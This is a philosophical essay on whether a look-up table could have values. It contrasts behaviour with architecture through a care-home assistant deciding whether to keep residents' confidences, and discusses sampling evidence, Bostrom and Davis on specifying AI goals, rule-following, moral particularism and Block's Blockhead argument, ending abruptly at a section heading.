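# Can a look-up table have values? Behaviour, architecture and what it takes to implement a value system

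## Look-up tables, value systems and two separate questions

A look-up table stores each input together with its output and answers by finding the matching entry. A printed table of square roots is one example. Philosophers of mind use look-up tables to test theories that tie having a mind, or being in a particular mental state, to behaviour. A table can give right answers without working anything out, which casts doubt on the idea that giving right answers is enough for having a mind or a particular mental state.

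The same problem arises with values. If a person or machine acts well in every case anyone has checked, observers will usually credit it with good values. If they then learned that a stored list had produced all this conduct, some would withdraw the credit and others would see no reason to. Who is right depends on what it takes to have a value and on how much of the conduct anyone has seen.

### What a system does and how it does it

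Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* describes how engineers and schoolchildren used large tables of square roots until the 1970s, when a five-line program on electronic calculators replaced them. The program runs Newton's method. To find the square root of 2, it starts with a guess of 1, divides 2 by the guess, averages the result with the guess, and repeats. The first four guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, and the error in the fourth is about two millionths before rounding. The program calculates each root instead of storing it, but for any number in the table, someone who saw only the answers, rounded to the same number of places, could not tell which method produced them.

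A policy is the full mapping from situations, or from whole histories of situations, to actions, however the system produces it. *Intelligent Agents* calls this the agent function and distinguishes it from the agent program, which is what actually runs. Its example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The cleaner senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. If the square is dirty, it sucks; otherwise it moves to the other square. It can sense four different things at each step, so a table indexed by everything it has sensed so far needs 4<sup>T</sup> entries for the histories of length T alone, which is more than a million at the tenth step. A three-line program can produce the same policy, because the cleaner's action depends only on what it currently senses.

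The table and the three-line program differ in architecture, meaning the internal states and processes that produce a policy and how they cause one another. Russell and Norvig use "architecture" for the hardware, so their "program" is closer to what philosophers mean by it here. Russell and Norvig write that someone who has specified the agent's choice for every possible history has said "more or less everything there is to say about the agent". That seems fair for a person who only wants a clean floor. The dispute is mostly about whether it is also true of a system's values.

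Two kinds of table matter for that dispute. A partial table covers only some possible inputs and gives a fixed default output for the rest. A complete table, which is imaginary, has an entry for every input the system could receive, including whole histories of inputs. The only thing that changes inside it is a record of the inputs so far. It adds each new input to this record, finds the updated record in its list, and produces the action listed beside it.

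### A resident's secret

A care home might use an assistant program with a speaker in each room. Occasionally a resident tells it something and asks that the family not find out, and the assistant must either keep the confidence or break it. Privacy is a reason to keep it, but safety is a reason to break it when silence could get the resident hurt. The European project ACCOMPANY, which worked on robots for older people living at home, included both privacy and safety among the six values it proposed to guide such machines. Its *Deliverable D6.6* (2014) defines safety as "being able readily to avoid pain or harm".

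To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a nurse scores every such situation from 0 to 9 on four things: how firmly the resident asked for secrecy (*f*), how intimate the matter is (*i*), how likely harm is if the family does not know (*l*), and how severe that harm would be (*s*). That gives 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible cases. The scoring takes a good deal of moral judgement, which a real assistant would have to exercise for itself, but both versions of the assistant get the same help from the nurse.

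The engineers build one version as a partial table. It holds 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, each with "tell" or "keep private" beside it, and for any case it does not hold it returns the default, "keep private". They build the other version as a rule, which adds *f* and *i* to get a privacy score, adds *l* and *s* to get a safety score, and compares them:

> tell the family if *l* + *s* > *f* + *i*; otherwise keep private.

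Here are four of the stored cases, with the scores the rule computes for them.

| What the resident wants kept from the family | *f*, *i* | Privacy score | *l*, *s* | Safety score | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A romance with another resident | 9, 9 | 18 | 1, 2 | 3 | keep private |
| Two falls in the bathroom this week | 7, 4 | 11 | 8, 8 | 16 | tell |
| Skipping heart tablets some nights | 8, 5 | 13 | 6, 8 | 14 | tell |
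| Money lost to a fraudulent caller | 9, 7 | 16 | 8, 6 | 14 | keep private |

The two versions can agree on all 1,000 stored cases, and the engineers can guarantee it. They run the rule on each of the thousand and copy its answers into the table. (Going the other way is harder. If somebody filled in the table by hand and wrote "tell" for one case and "keep private" for another with the same pair of scores, no rule of this simple form would match it.)

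A reader may well think the fraud case should get the opposite answer. In the table, an engineer can change that one entry and leave every other answer as it was. In the rule, the natural repair is to give severity more weight. Counting it double raises the safety score for the fraud to 20, which changes the answer to "tell", but it also changes the answers to a great many other cases, including ones nobody was thinking about. *Intelligent Agents* describes the same contrast in an automated taxi. A taxi that plans its route towards a goal needs only a new destination to drive somewhere else, while one that runs on fixed rules for when to turn needs all of those rules replaced.

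A value system is a set of values and the ways of weighing them, limiting them and applying them to cases. The rule has a crude version of most of this. Its two scores stand for the two values, the comparison weighs them, and the additions apply them to the case. It has no limits, but an engineer could add one, such as that the assistant never passes on a medical diagnosis, whatever the scores. The table contains only the answers that such a system would give.

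We cannot yet conclude that the rule has values and the table does not. The engineers call a sum of two digits a "privacy score", but that name does not show that the rule values privacy. Having a value may also require more than the rule supplies. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value, argues that preference orderings (rankings of outcomes) and utility functions (which assign a number to each outcome) do not reliably distinguish enduring values from fleeting preferences and other signals. The care-home rule is close to a utility function. A resident's passing embarrassment and her lifelong insistence on managing her own affairs could both be scored 9 for firmness, and the rule would then treat them alike.

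### The evidential question

An inspector tests both versions on the 1,000 stored cases and gets identical results. If the answers are acceptable, both versions have behavioural adequacy, which means only that they give acceptable outputs on the cases somebody has examined. The inspector also wants to conclude that the assistant gives privacy and safety proper weight and will continue to do so. The evidential question is whether good behaviour on examined cases is good evidence of good values.

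For a partial table, we can quantify the worry. The rule gives "tell" in 4,665 of the 10,000 possible cases. (The two scores are equal in 670 cases, and the rest split evenly.) The table can store at most 1,000 of those 4,665. So whichever cases the engineers stored, at least 3,665 remain in which the rule would alert the family but the table would return "keep private", because that is its default and not because of anything about the resident. None of these cases is in the inspector's record.

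The rule and the table are not the only two candidates. Each of the 9,000 unexamined cases could get either answer, so 2<sup>9,000</sup> different policies fit the record perfectly, a number with 2,710 digits. Nearly all of those policies scatter their answers with no pattern, and nobody would build them or stumble on them, so the record may still be decent evidence once one takes into account which systems are likely to exist. But narrowing the candidates this way depends on background knowledge that the thousand correct answers do not supply.

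The philosopher Ned Block makes a related point in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* about the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its typed answers from a person's. A machine may pass by accident, so passing is not conclusive evidence even of a disposition to pass. A disposition covers what the machine would do across a whole range of inputs, and a test samples only a few of them. An argument that infers a value system from test results must therefore first infer the machine's policy from the sample, and then infer its values from the policy.

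### The constitutive question

Suppose the engineers finish the table by running the rule on the remaining 9,000 cases and copying in the answers, so the default is never used again. In this miniature world, where each case stands alone, the table is then complete and would fit on a phone. A real assistant would need a far larger table, because the right answer can depend on what happened earlier. For example, the resident may have withdrawn her request on Tuesday, or the daughter may already know. The table would then need an entry for every possible history, and there are 100 million histories of two cases and 10<sup>28</sup> of seven.

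No one will ever build such a table for a real care home. *Intelligent Agents* gives general reasons why: no physical system could store tables of this sort, no designer would have time to write them, and no system could learn all the entries from experience. Even when a table is small enough to be feasible, its form gives the designer no guidance about what to put in it. *Intelligent Agents* still acknowledges that a table-driven agent with the right entries does what its designers want, because it implements the desired function exactly.

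The complete table and the rule give the same answer in every possible case, so the inspector cannot tell them apart by testing their answers. She knows everything about what the table would do. If it still makes sense for her to ask whether the table has any values, she is asking about something other than its behaviour. The constitutive question is whether right behaviour in every possible case would *amount to* having good values.

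Philosophers have studied this distinction most thoroughly for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) observes that acting as though something is the case is normally fairly good evidence that one believes it. Philosophers disagree about whether an overall disposition to act that way is the belief itself or an outward sign of something further. Replacing "believe" with "value" turns this contrast into the one between the inspector's two problems.

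Block set up his discussion so that sampling would not matter. The definition of intelligence he attacked requires sensible replies to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be", so it does not depend on anyone's skill at thinking up hard questions. He argued that a machine working from a stored list could meet that standard without having any intelligence. Whether his argument also applies to values is a separate question.

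Several theories of mind bear on the constitutive question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, analytical behaviourists hold that to attribute a mental state to someone is to say how that person tends to behave in various situations. Functionalists hold that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its role in the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes this role as the state's causal relations to sensory stimulation, behaviour and other mental states. Interpretationists, most famously Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can make good sense of its behaviour by attributing them to it.

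Answering the evidential question does not settle the constitutive one, or the reverse, but people move from the first to the second without noticing. This is understandable, since we learn words like "believe" and "want" by watching what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the step from "behaviour warrants the attribution of belief" to "believing consists in behaviour" short and in some ways appealing. Yet someone could deny that a complete table has values and still put great trust in a long record of good conduct, reasoning that complete tables do not exist and that whatever handled all those unforeseen situations was almost certainly not looking them up. Someone else might think that having good values is just behaving rightly in every possible case, but that view does not help with the inspection, because the inspector has seen 1,000 cases and the claim covers 10,000.

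## What good conduct on typical cases shows, and why a partial table fails on new ones

The care-home inspector has a record of good answers and wants to reach a verdict on the assistant's values. Written out in full, her argument might go like this:

1. The assistant gave an acceptable answer in every case I examined.
2. A system that gives acceptable answers in every examined case would also give them in the unexamined ones.
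3. A system that would give acceptable answers in every case has good values.
4. So the assistant has good values.

The partial table shows that premise 2 is false. It passes the inspection on its 1,000 stored cases, but when a resident mentions chest pains and asks the assistant not to worry her son, the assistant tells him nothing, because nobody stored that case and the default is silence. The table is not a counterexample to premise 3, because that premise is about systems that give acceptable answers in every case, and the partial table does not.

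Few people would defend premise 2 as it stands. People rely instead on a weaker premise, such as that a system which does well on a fair sample of cases will probably do well on most others. How far the inspector can trust this weaker premise depends on how she picked her cases and what else she knows about the system.

### Counting and sampling

Suppose the engineers replace the nurse's four scores with twenty yes-or-no questions, such as whether the resident asked for secrecy, whether she has fallen this month and whether her daughter manages her money. Twenty questions give 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 possible cases, and a table with 1,000 rows covers less than 0.1% of them. Each further question doubles the number of cases.

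Most of the missing cases do not closely resemble any stored one. For each row, 20 cases differ from it in one answer and 190 differ in two. The rows and all these similar cases come to at most 211,000, about a fifth of the total. The other four-fifths differ from every stored row in at least three answers.

This count makes the table look worse than it would in daily use, because some cases come up far more often than others. A few hundred situations might account for nearly everything that residents bring up in a year, and a table that holds those will seldom go wrong on an ordinary day. The inspector can test this by drawing *n* cases independently from the stream of daily cases. An assistant that fails at a rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of passing them all, which is about 5% for *p* = 0.3% and *n* = 1,000. So if the assistant passes all thousand cases, she can conclude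 with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%.

Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects and call it the rule of three. If none of *n* patients suffers the effect, the upper limit on its probability is 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to methods, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and warns that finding no cases of harm does not show that a treatment is harmless. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. The same question applies to the inspector, who will record a pass whenever she fails to recognise a bad answer.

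With a failure rate of up to 0.3%, an assistant that is told 10,000 confidences a year could mishandle 30 of them. An assistant that fails once in a thousand cases has a 37% chance of completing the whole test without a failure.

More importantly, the limit holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. The inspector took all of hers from the thousand that the engineers had stored, so she can't conclude anything from her result about the other 9,000. If she had picked cases at random from all 10,000, she would quickly have found one where the table departs from the rule. There are at least 3,665 such cases, so the table's chance of matching the rule on even ten random cases is at most about 1%.

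Outside this miniature world, nobody has a list of all possible situations. She can sample what residents said this year, but next year may be different. Suppose that 99.9% of this year's cases match a stored row and the table gets the other 0.1% wrong. Then the home opens a dementia ward, and one case in five is now of a kind the table lacks. The table's failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 20%, although the table hasn't changed and her test was sound when she ran it.

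### Bostrom's argument against lists, and Davis's reply

In chapter 12 of *Superintelligence* (2014), on how to give an AI a goal, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that nobody could list every situation a superintelligence might meet and specify an action for each, or list every possible world and assign each a value. He thinks this is true of anything much more complicated than tic-tac-toe. (A tic-tac-toe board has nine squares, each of which is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so it has at most 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 positions.) An agent's motivation therefore "cannot be specified as a comprehensive lookup table". Designers have to express it more abstractly, as "a formula or rule" that the agent can use in any situation. For example, they could give the agent a utility function and have it choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible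 outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

This claim is about what designers can write down. It does not imply that a complete table, if one existed, would lack values. Designers can easily write partial tables, but these fail for the reasons already given.

A formula has a different problem, which is that its terms are hard to define. Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language has "happiness" as a basic term, and defining it with similar words is not enough, because the definition must eventually reach mathematical operators and memory addresses. He compares this with vision, where finding the pepper jar in the kitchen feels effortless but takes an enormous amount of computation that we never notice. He thinks our values have a similar hidden complexity. He concludes that writing out any plausible human value in full is hopeless, and turns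 instead to ways a machine might acquire values.

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) thinks Bostrom has made the problem look harder than it is. Bostrom assumes that somebody will solve vision, a central problem of AI, and Davis asks why he assumes that ethics will stay unsolved. Davis calls an understanding of ordinary human ethics "one of the easier problems facing AI". A machine would need that understanding to follow a story, or to manipulate people as skilfully as Bostrom fears. Davis finds it hard to see the technical difficulty in getting a machine that understands human morality to follow it.

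Davis also proposes naming a collection of admirable people, now dead, whose biographies the machine has read, and instructing it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." He intends this only as a minimal standard, enough to stop a superintelligence from enslaving or exterminating us, and he accepts that it cannot work until machines understand a great deal.

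Davis and Bostrom agree about lists. Davis's instruction is itself an abstract rule, and applying it depends almost entirely on the machine's grasp of what those people would have disapproved of. In *Superintelligence 20*, an online reading-group discussion of the chapter, one commenter suspected him of hiding a lot in the word "disapprove". Another thought that he greatly underestimates how many moral questions nobody has yet considered. Both complaints are about novel cases. Florence Nightingale's biography, for example, does not settle whether she would have disapproved of a speaker that listens in every bedroom.

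Davis's case seems stronger on understanding than on motivation. Language models now discuss moral cases fluently, though researchers still test whether their answers hold up when somebody rewords the dilemma. But his example of the master manipulator counts against his last step, because a good con artist understands well what people consider moral and uses this understanding to rob them.

### Many rules fit the same examples

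If a machine is to learn a rule from examples, there must be some reason it learns that rule and not another that fits the same examples. In the four care-home cases, the assistant kept a romance and a fraud private, and told the family about falls and skipped heart tablets. The engineers' rule, which compares the safety score (*l* + *s*) with the privacy score (*f* + *i*), fits all four cases. So do the rules "tell if the danger is to the resident's body" and "tell if harm is likely (*l* at least 6) and severe (*s* at least 8)".

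Now a resident plans to sign her house over to a man she met last month, and the nurse scores the case *f* = 5, *i* = 5, *l* = 9, *s* = 9. The engineers' rule and the threshold rule both give "tell", but the rule about bodily danger gives "keep private". For an itchy rash that she is slightly shy about (*f* = 2, *i* = 3, *l* = 5, *s* = 2), the threshold rule gives "keep private", while the other two would have the assistant tell her family.

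Ludwig Wittgenstein made the general point with the example of a pupil who learns to "add 2", continues the series correctly as far as 1000, and then writes 1004, 1008. The philosopher John McDowell (1979) uses this example in *Virtue and Reason* to argue against the idea that understanding a rule is an inner mechanism that we infer from behaviour and that guarantees the right continuation. Whatever the pupil has done so far, including saying "Look, I'm adding 2 each time", covers only a finite part of the series, so it is always compatible with his continuing differently later.

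Saul Kripke turned the example into a sceptical argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. Suppose you have never dealt with numbers larger than 57, and you now work out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you always meant a different function, *quus*, which matches addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, you should have answered 5. All your past sums fit both functions. You might reply that you learned a general instruction for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the instruction in the same way. You might appeal to your dispositions, the answers you would give if asked. But these are finite too. Some numbers are too large for you to have any disposition to add them, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers.

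Kripke's sceptic allows you perfect access to every fact about your past behaviour and your mind, and asks which of these facts *makes it the case* that you meant plus. Since evidence is not the main issue, the puzzle is closer to the constitutive question than to the inspector's problem. The inspector can reasonably prefer simple rules to gerrymandered ones, as scientists do, and can reject quus, which Kripke calls "absolutely wild". But simplicity helps less in explaining what meaning plus consists in.

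Simplicity is not enough for the inspector to identify the rule either. The three care-home rules are about equally simple, and a sensible person could defend each of them, whereas in arithmetic one continuation stands out and the others look absurd. Someone who thinks that adults may waste their own money but that a family should know about physical danger is not making a mistake like the pupil's.

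### One added fact

Moral examples are also hard to extend because one more fact can reverse the verdict. In *The Right and the Good*, W. D. Ross (1930) considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose. They ought to go, but if they could help the victims of a serious accident on the way, they ought to stop and break the promise.

Ross explains such cases with *prima facie* duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it belongs to a kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it an actual duty if it belonged to no other morally significant kind. His provisional list covers keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not injuring others. Whether an act is an actual duty depends on all the morally significant kinds it belongs to. Ross offers some guidance about conflicts, such as that promises normally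 come before doing good unless the good is very great and the promise comparatively trivial, but he gives no formula. One studies the situation as fully as one can and forms a considered opinion, and "it is never more" than that.

The engineers' rule is a little like Ross's theory, in that privacy and safety each count in a fixed direction, but it uses addition where Ross relies on considered opinion. McDowell doubts that any such rule could replace judgement. On his view, a kind person is sensitive to what each situation requires, which includes more than other people's feelings. Suppose a resident will be upset if a carer moves him from the window seat, which seems a good reason to leave him there. If the carer then learns that someone else has a right to the seat, she should move him, even though he will still be upset. A person who could not see this would not fully have the virtue of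 kindness.

McDowell argues that nobody could write this sensitivity down as a code. However subtle the rules, there would be cases where applying them mechanically struck their own author as wrong, even if the author had not changed their mind. Philosophers call this the *uncodifiability* of morality. McDowell also denies that a courageous person, in the right circumstances, weighs danger against stronger reasons. The danger is *silenced*, meaning that in that situation it is no reason at all for running away. A system that gave danger a small score in such a case would choose the same action but would misrepresent how a courageous person sees the situation.

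Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of moral particularism, goes further than Ross. Particularists hold that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy bases this on the *holism of reasons*, the view that a feature which is a reason in one case may be no reason, or even an opposing reason, in another. It is considerate to wipe the sweat from someone's brow, but if he is sweating because he is torturing somebody, his sweat gives us no reason to wipe it. A follower of Ross could answer that a slight reason remains and that the torture hugely outweighs it, but Dancy denies that any reason remains.

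If Dancy is right, changing the weights cannot fix the engineers' rule. Suppose a resident insists as firmly as she can (*f* = 9) that nobody must hear about some cheques she has signed, but her nephew turns out to be cashing them and to have told her to insist. Her firmness is now a reason for alarm, yet under the rule a higher *f* always favours silence. A smaller positive weight would still count her firmness in favour of silence, and a negative weight would treat firmness wrongly in all the ordinary cases.

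None of this helps the partial table, which has a verdict for each stored case and nothing that bears on any other. Dancy thinks experience teaches a good judge a range of ways in which a feature can matter, not merely a lot of verdicts, and that the judge carries this knowledge over to new cases. He compares it with knowing the word "and". A competent speaker understands "two and two make four" and "And what do you think you are doing?", although neither is a plain case of joining two statements.

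### The generalist reply

Generalists, who think that moral thought depends on principles, can accept nearly all these examples. If firmness stops counting when someone who stands to gain has put pressure on the resident, the engineers can add that condition to the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports this reply, which accepts holism but adds that the exceptions follow a pattern. For example, the fact that a remark is funny is normally a reason to make it, but it may be no reason if the remark would also be offensive, and a stronger one if the mood is too gloomy. Somebody could write these conditions down. Generalists also have an answer to McDowell's favoured comparison between moral judgement and perception. A fluent speaker can see that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to cite a rule, but grammar may still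 have rules.

Dancy replies that the added conditions are not part of the reason. Suppose we say that a promise gives a reason to act provided that the act is not immoral and nobody extracted the promise by duress. The absence of duress does not itself count in favour of keeping the promise; it only allows the promise to count. The long condition therefore guarantees that it contains a reason, but Dancy does not see why a reason should need that guarantee. This seems a fair point about what reasons are, but the engineers could ignore it and program the long condition if it gives the right answers. They have more cause to worry about whether the list of conditions ever ends.

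Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that moral knowledge must depend on principles. They say that practically wise people reliably reach moral knowledge across a full range of new circumstances, and that this would be impossible unless a finite number of considerations could serve as reasons and a finite number of further conditions affected them in regular ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the main objections. People seem to gain knowledge in other fields without relying on principles, and perhaps nobody is as wise as the argument requires. Moral skill might also range widely and still fail in utterly new circumstances.

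McKeever and Ridge are surely right that something finite produces the skill, because it has to fit inside a human head. But that mechanism might be too complicated for anyone to state as a set of moral principles. The particularist could then be right about principles even if there is some pattern to learn, as the generalist claims.

Particularists and their opponents both accept that a list of correct verdicts could exist in principle. Two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way, so there is a huge function from complete descriptions of cases to verdicts. This function is more or less what a complete table of right answers would contain. Neither side calls it a moral principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. So a particularist can accept the possibility of the table and deny only that anyone could shorten it into a code.

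### Are people any different?

A care home manager reads a new carer's references, watches her work for a few months, and then leaves her alone with the residents at night. This looks reckless if good conduct on typical cases is such limited evidence.

The usual reply is that the manager relies on what people have in common as well as on the carer's conduct. People have similar brains and feelings, and they grew up among other people. No human being deals with confidences by memorising a thousand cases and keeping quiet in all the others. So when a carer keeps one resident's romance secret and reports another's falls, the manager can infer that she understands privacy and danger, and can expect her to see what is wrong with the nephew and his cheques.

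As an answer to the worry about tables, this is a good reply. It supplies the kind of background knowledge that the inspector lacked. It is not circular either, since we know about human brains and human childhoods from much more than this carer's record. (It would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who could raise the same question about what the whole species means by "plus".)

The reply is much weaker for values. Carers who steal from residents also have human brains, and some have clean records until someone checks the accounts. Our shared make-up includes both the ability to understand what other people care about and an interest in our own reputation. McDowell holds that an act does not show kindness if the agent needed a further incentive to do it, such as the rewards of a good reputation. But in most typical cases colleagues are around, so that incentive is present. A carer who wants to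 be well thought of and a carer who is fond of the residents may act alike all day and differ only on the night shift. So our shared make-up is decent evidence that a person will understand a new case, but weaker evidence that she will act well in it. Employers act as though they know this when they check criminal records, and some also require a second signature before anyone hands out strong drugs.

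Shared make-up does not guarantee good judgement in strange cases either. Suppose the assistant has kept recordings of a resident who has died, and her children want to hear them. An excellent carer with thirty years' experience might have no idea what to do.

An inspector who tests a machine cannot assume that it shares this make-up, so she can conclude less from its record than she could from the same record in a person. She can partly compensate by finding out how the engineers built it. If she opens the program and sees a thousand rows and a default, she learns more about the unexamined cases than she would from another thousand successful tests on stored cases. A machine that learned from examples is harder to judge, because there may be no list to read and she cannot assume that it learned from the examples what a person would have.

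## A table that covers every case: Block's argument

The partial table fails when a resident raises a case that nobody stored. Block's machine avoids this problem because its programmers have stored a reply to everything anyone could say to it. Block designed it as a counterexample to the definition of intelligence that requires only sensible replies. ("Intelligent" here means able to think or reason at all, not cleverer than other people.) If the machine replies sensibly to everything and still lacks intelligence, then there is more to intelligence than behaviour.

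### Why the older objections were not enough

Philosophers already had strong arguments against behaviourism, including one from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Suppose a behaviourist defines wanting an ice cream cone as being disposed to grasp one when it is offered. A woman who wants a cone will not grasp it if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease, or if she has a stronger desire not to owe the giver a favour. What a desire leads her to do depends on her beliefs and other desires, so a behaviourist cannot define the desire by behaviour alone.

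Hilary Putnam's argument relies on perfect actors. He imagined "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. If they are possible, a disposition to wince and groan is not necessary for pain. Perfect pretenders, who feel nothing but always act as if they were in pain, would show that it is not sufficient either. Someone in pain who has ordinary preferences can behave in the same way as someone who feels no pain but has an overwhelming desire to seem to be in pain.

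Block accepts these arguments for belief, desire and pain, but he noticed that for intelligence they show only that a disposition to act intelligently is not necessary. An intelligent machine might act stupidly because it believed that acting intelligently was against its interests. The arguments do not show that sensible behaviour is insufficient, because it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. Anything that good at pretending would have to be intelligent. A behaviourist can even answer the objection about necessity by speaking of a capacity instead of a disposition, since a machine that chooses to act stupidly still has the capacity to reply sensibly. To refute the behaviourist, Block needed something that replies sensibly to everything without wanting, believing or pretending anything.

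### The machine

Block starts with everything that two parties could type to each other in an hour. Because a keyboard has a finite number of keys and typing speed is limited, the number of these "typable strings" is enormous but finite. A large and clever team of programmers goes through them and keeps the "sensible strings", which read as conversations in which the machine's side makes sense. The standard is generous enough that a nonsensical reply counts as sensible if the judge types "Let's see you talk nonsense".

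The machine stores the sensible strings and uses them like this:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.

The machine carries on in the same way until the hour is up. Block also describes a version that stores a tree. For each sentence the judge might open with, the programmers write one sensible reply. Below that reply they list everything the judge might type next, write one reply to each, and continue downwards. Every possible conversation is then a path from the top of the tree to the bottom.

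The programmers can write convincing replies more easily if they simulate one person. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose errant nephew has sat her in front of a teletype to answer "silly" questions. Block renames her Aunt Bubbles in a later textbook chapter, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, and gives some sample replies. When the judge tells her to explain general relativity, she suggests asking her nephew, who is the professor. If the judge then types "xyxyxyxyxyxyxy!", she says her nephew warned her about weird messages.

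Philosophers now often call the machine "Blockhead". The basic idea is older than Block's paper. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, traces it to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who pointed out in 1956 that designers could in principle give a machine a ready-made answer for every possible input. With well-chosen answers, the machine would meet Turing's standard but would not fit our usual idea of thinking.

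So far the machine only types, but a care-home assistant may also have to fetch a nurse. Block argues that programmers could extend the method to everything a robot does. He imagines Martians whose eyes send their brains a series of black-and-white dot pictures. A picture made of 1,000 dots can take only 2<sup>1,000</sup> forms, and ten such pictures in a row only 2<sup>10,000</sup>, so a Martian could see only a finite number of things in a given time. Nobody would deny that Martians were intelligent merely because they had eyes like this. An intelligent being could therefore have a finite number of possible inputs, and programmers could in principle give a robot a complete table that lists every sequence of them with a response beside it.

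### The argument for psychologism

Block's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A machine that looks up its replies in a complete list of sensible conversations is logically possible.
2. This machine can reply sensibly to any series of remarks.
3. This machine is not intelligent.
4. So the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks is not sufficient for intelligence.
5. An intelligent being could have the same behavioural capacities as such a machine and differ from it in how it processes information.
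6. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

The last line is the view Block calls psychologism. He admits that his description of the machine does not quite establish premise 5, since he has not shown that the machine would reply exactly as a real person would. But the programmers could use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say.

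The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a man who understands only English but memorises a stock of replies in Chinese. The man could use them to hold a brilliant conversation, but the brilliance would not be his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* is less sure that the machine lacks intelligence. The machine does process information, though not very efficiently, and this, together with its behaviour, might be enough for some level of intelligence.

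### Size and time

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. The tree needs far fewer paths because it holds only one reply to each remark. But if the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, there are still 10<sup>750</sup> paths, far too many to store. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows the judge up to 500 characters at a time, mostly in common words, and gets about 10<sup>367</sup> possible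 inputs at every turn.

Block replies that he needs only logical possibility, because he is attacking a definition. If intelligence is by definition the capacity to pass the test, then an unintelligent test-passer is as impossible as a married bachelor, even in a universe with quite different laws of physics. (He also wonders whether matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit inside a human head.) His reply succeeds against a definition, but someone who treats good conversation only as evidence of intelligence can still dismiss the machine because of its size.

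Another objection is that programmers who have prepared an hour of conversation have nothing ready for the sixty-first minute. Block answers that they could prepare for a test of any given length, and that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years. The critic may reply that a person could go on for ever if she didn't die and had unlimited memory and enough motivation, while the machine would still run out of entries. Block accepts this difference. But to describe it, the critic has to separate the person's ability to use language from her memory and her motives, and a behaviourist is not entitled to theorise about the parts of a mind.

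### Grandmasters and Martians

Block uses a story about chess to argue that his condition about what goes on inside people doesn't change the meaning of "intelligent". Some readers will feel that it does, because we normally judge people's intelligence by what they say and do. In the story, Jones plays two of the world's best grandmasters at once, taking black against the first and white against the second. He waits for the first to move, makes the same move against the second, copies the second's reply in the first game, and so on. He is bound to draw both games or to win one and lose the other, which is an excellent result against such opponents. But he got the method from a comic book. When we find out, we stop treating his results as a sign of intelligence, without changing what we mean by the word.

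The story shows that our ordinary concept allows for performances that mislead us. It gives less support to premise 3, because Jones relies on two people who are thinking hard while he plays, and he would be helpless if either of them left. Block's machine needs nobody once it is running. Block addresses this difference in a footnote, saying that the machine is unintelligent because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort". He thinks it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it and its replies did not derive from anyone's thoughts.

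Psychologism can disqualify a machine for its simple processing without disqualifying every mind that works differently from ours. In reply to a critic who may doubt this, Block imagines that we meet Martians who act just as we do. We trade with them, watch their films and write for their journals. Then psychologists from the two planets discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours, as though different engineers had designed them. For example, one species might reason directly in English sentences while the other first translates them into an artificial logical language. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. Psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing cannot produce intelligent behaviour, and many other kinds may produce it.

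Block would like to say more about what the good kinds have in common, but he offers only that they have a certain "richness", which may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He compares himself to someone who rejects a definition of life because it implies that paper clips are alive, which one can do without having a better definition. The reasoning is valid, but most of us are more confident that a paper clip is not alive than that something that talks exactly like Aunt Bertha has no thoughts.

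### Ben-Yami and McDermott

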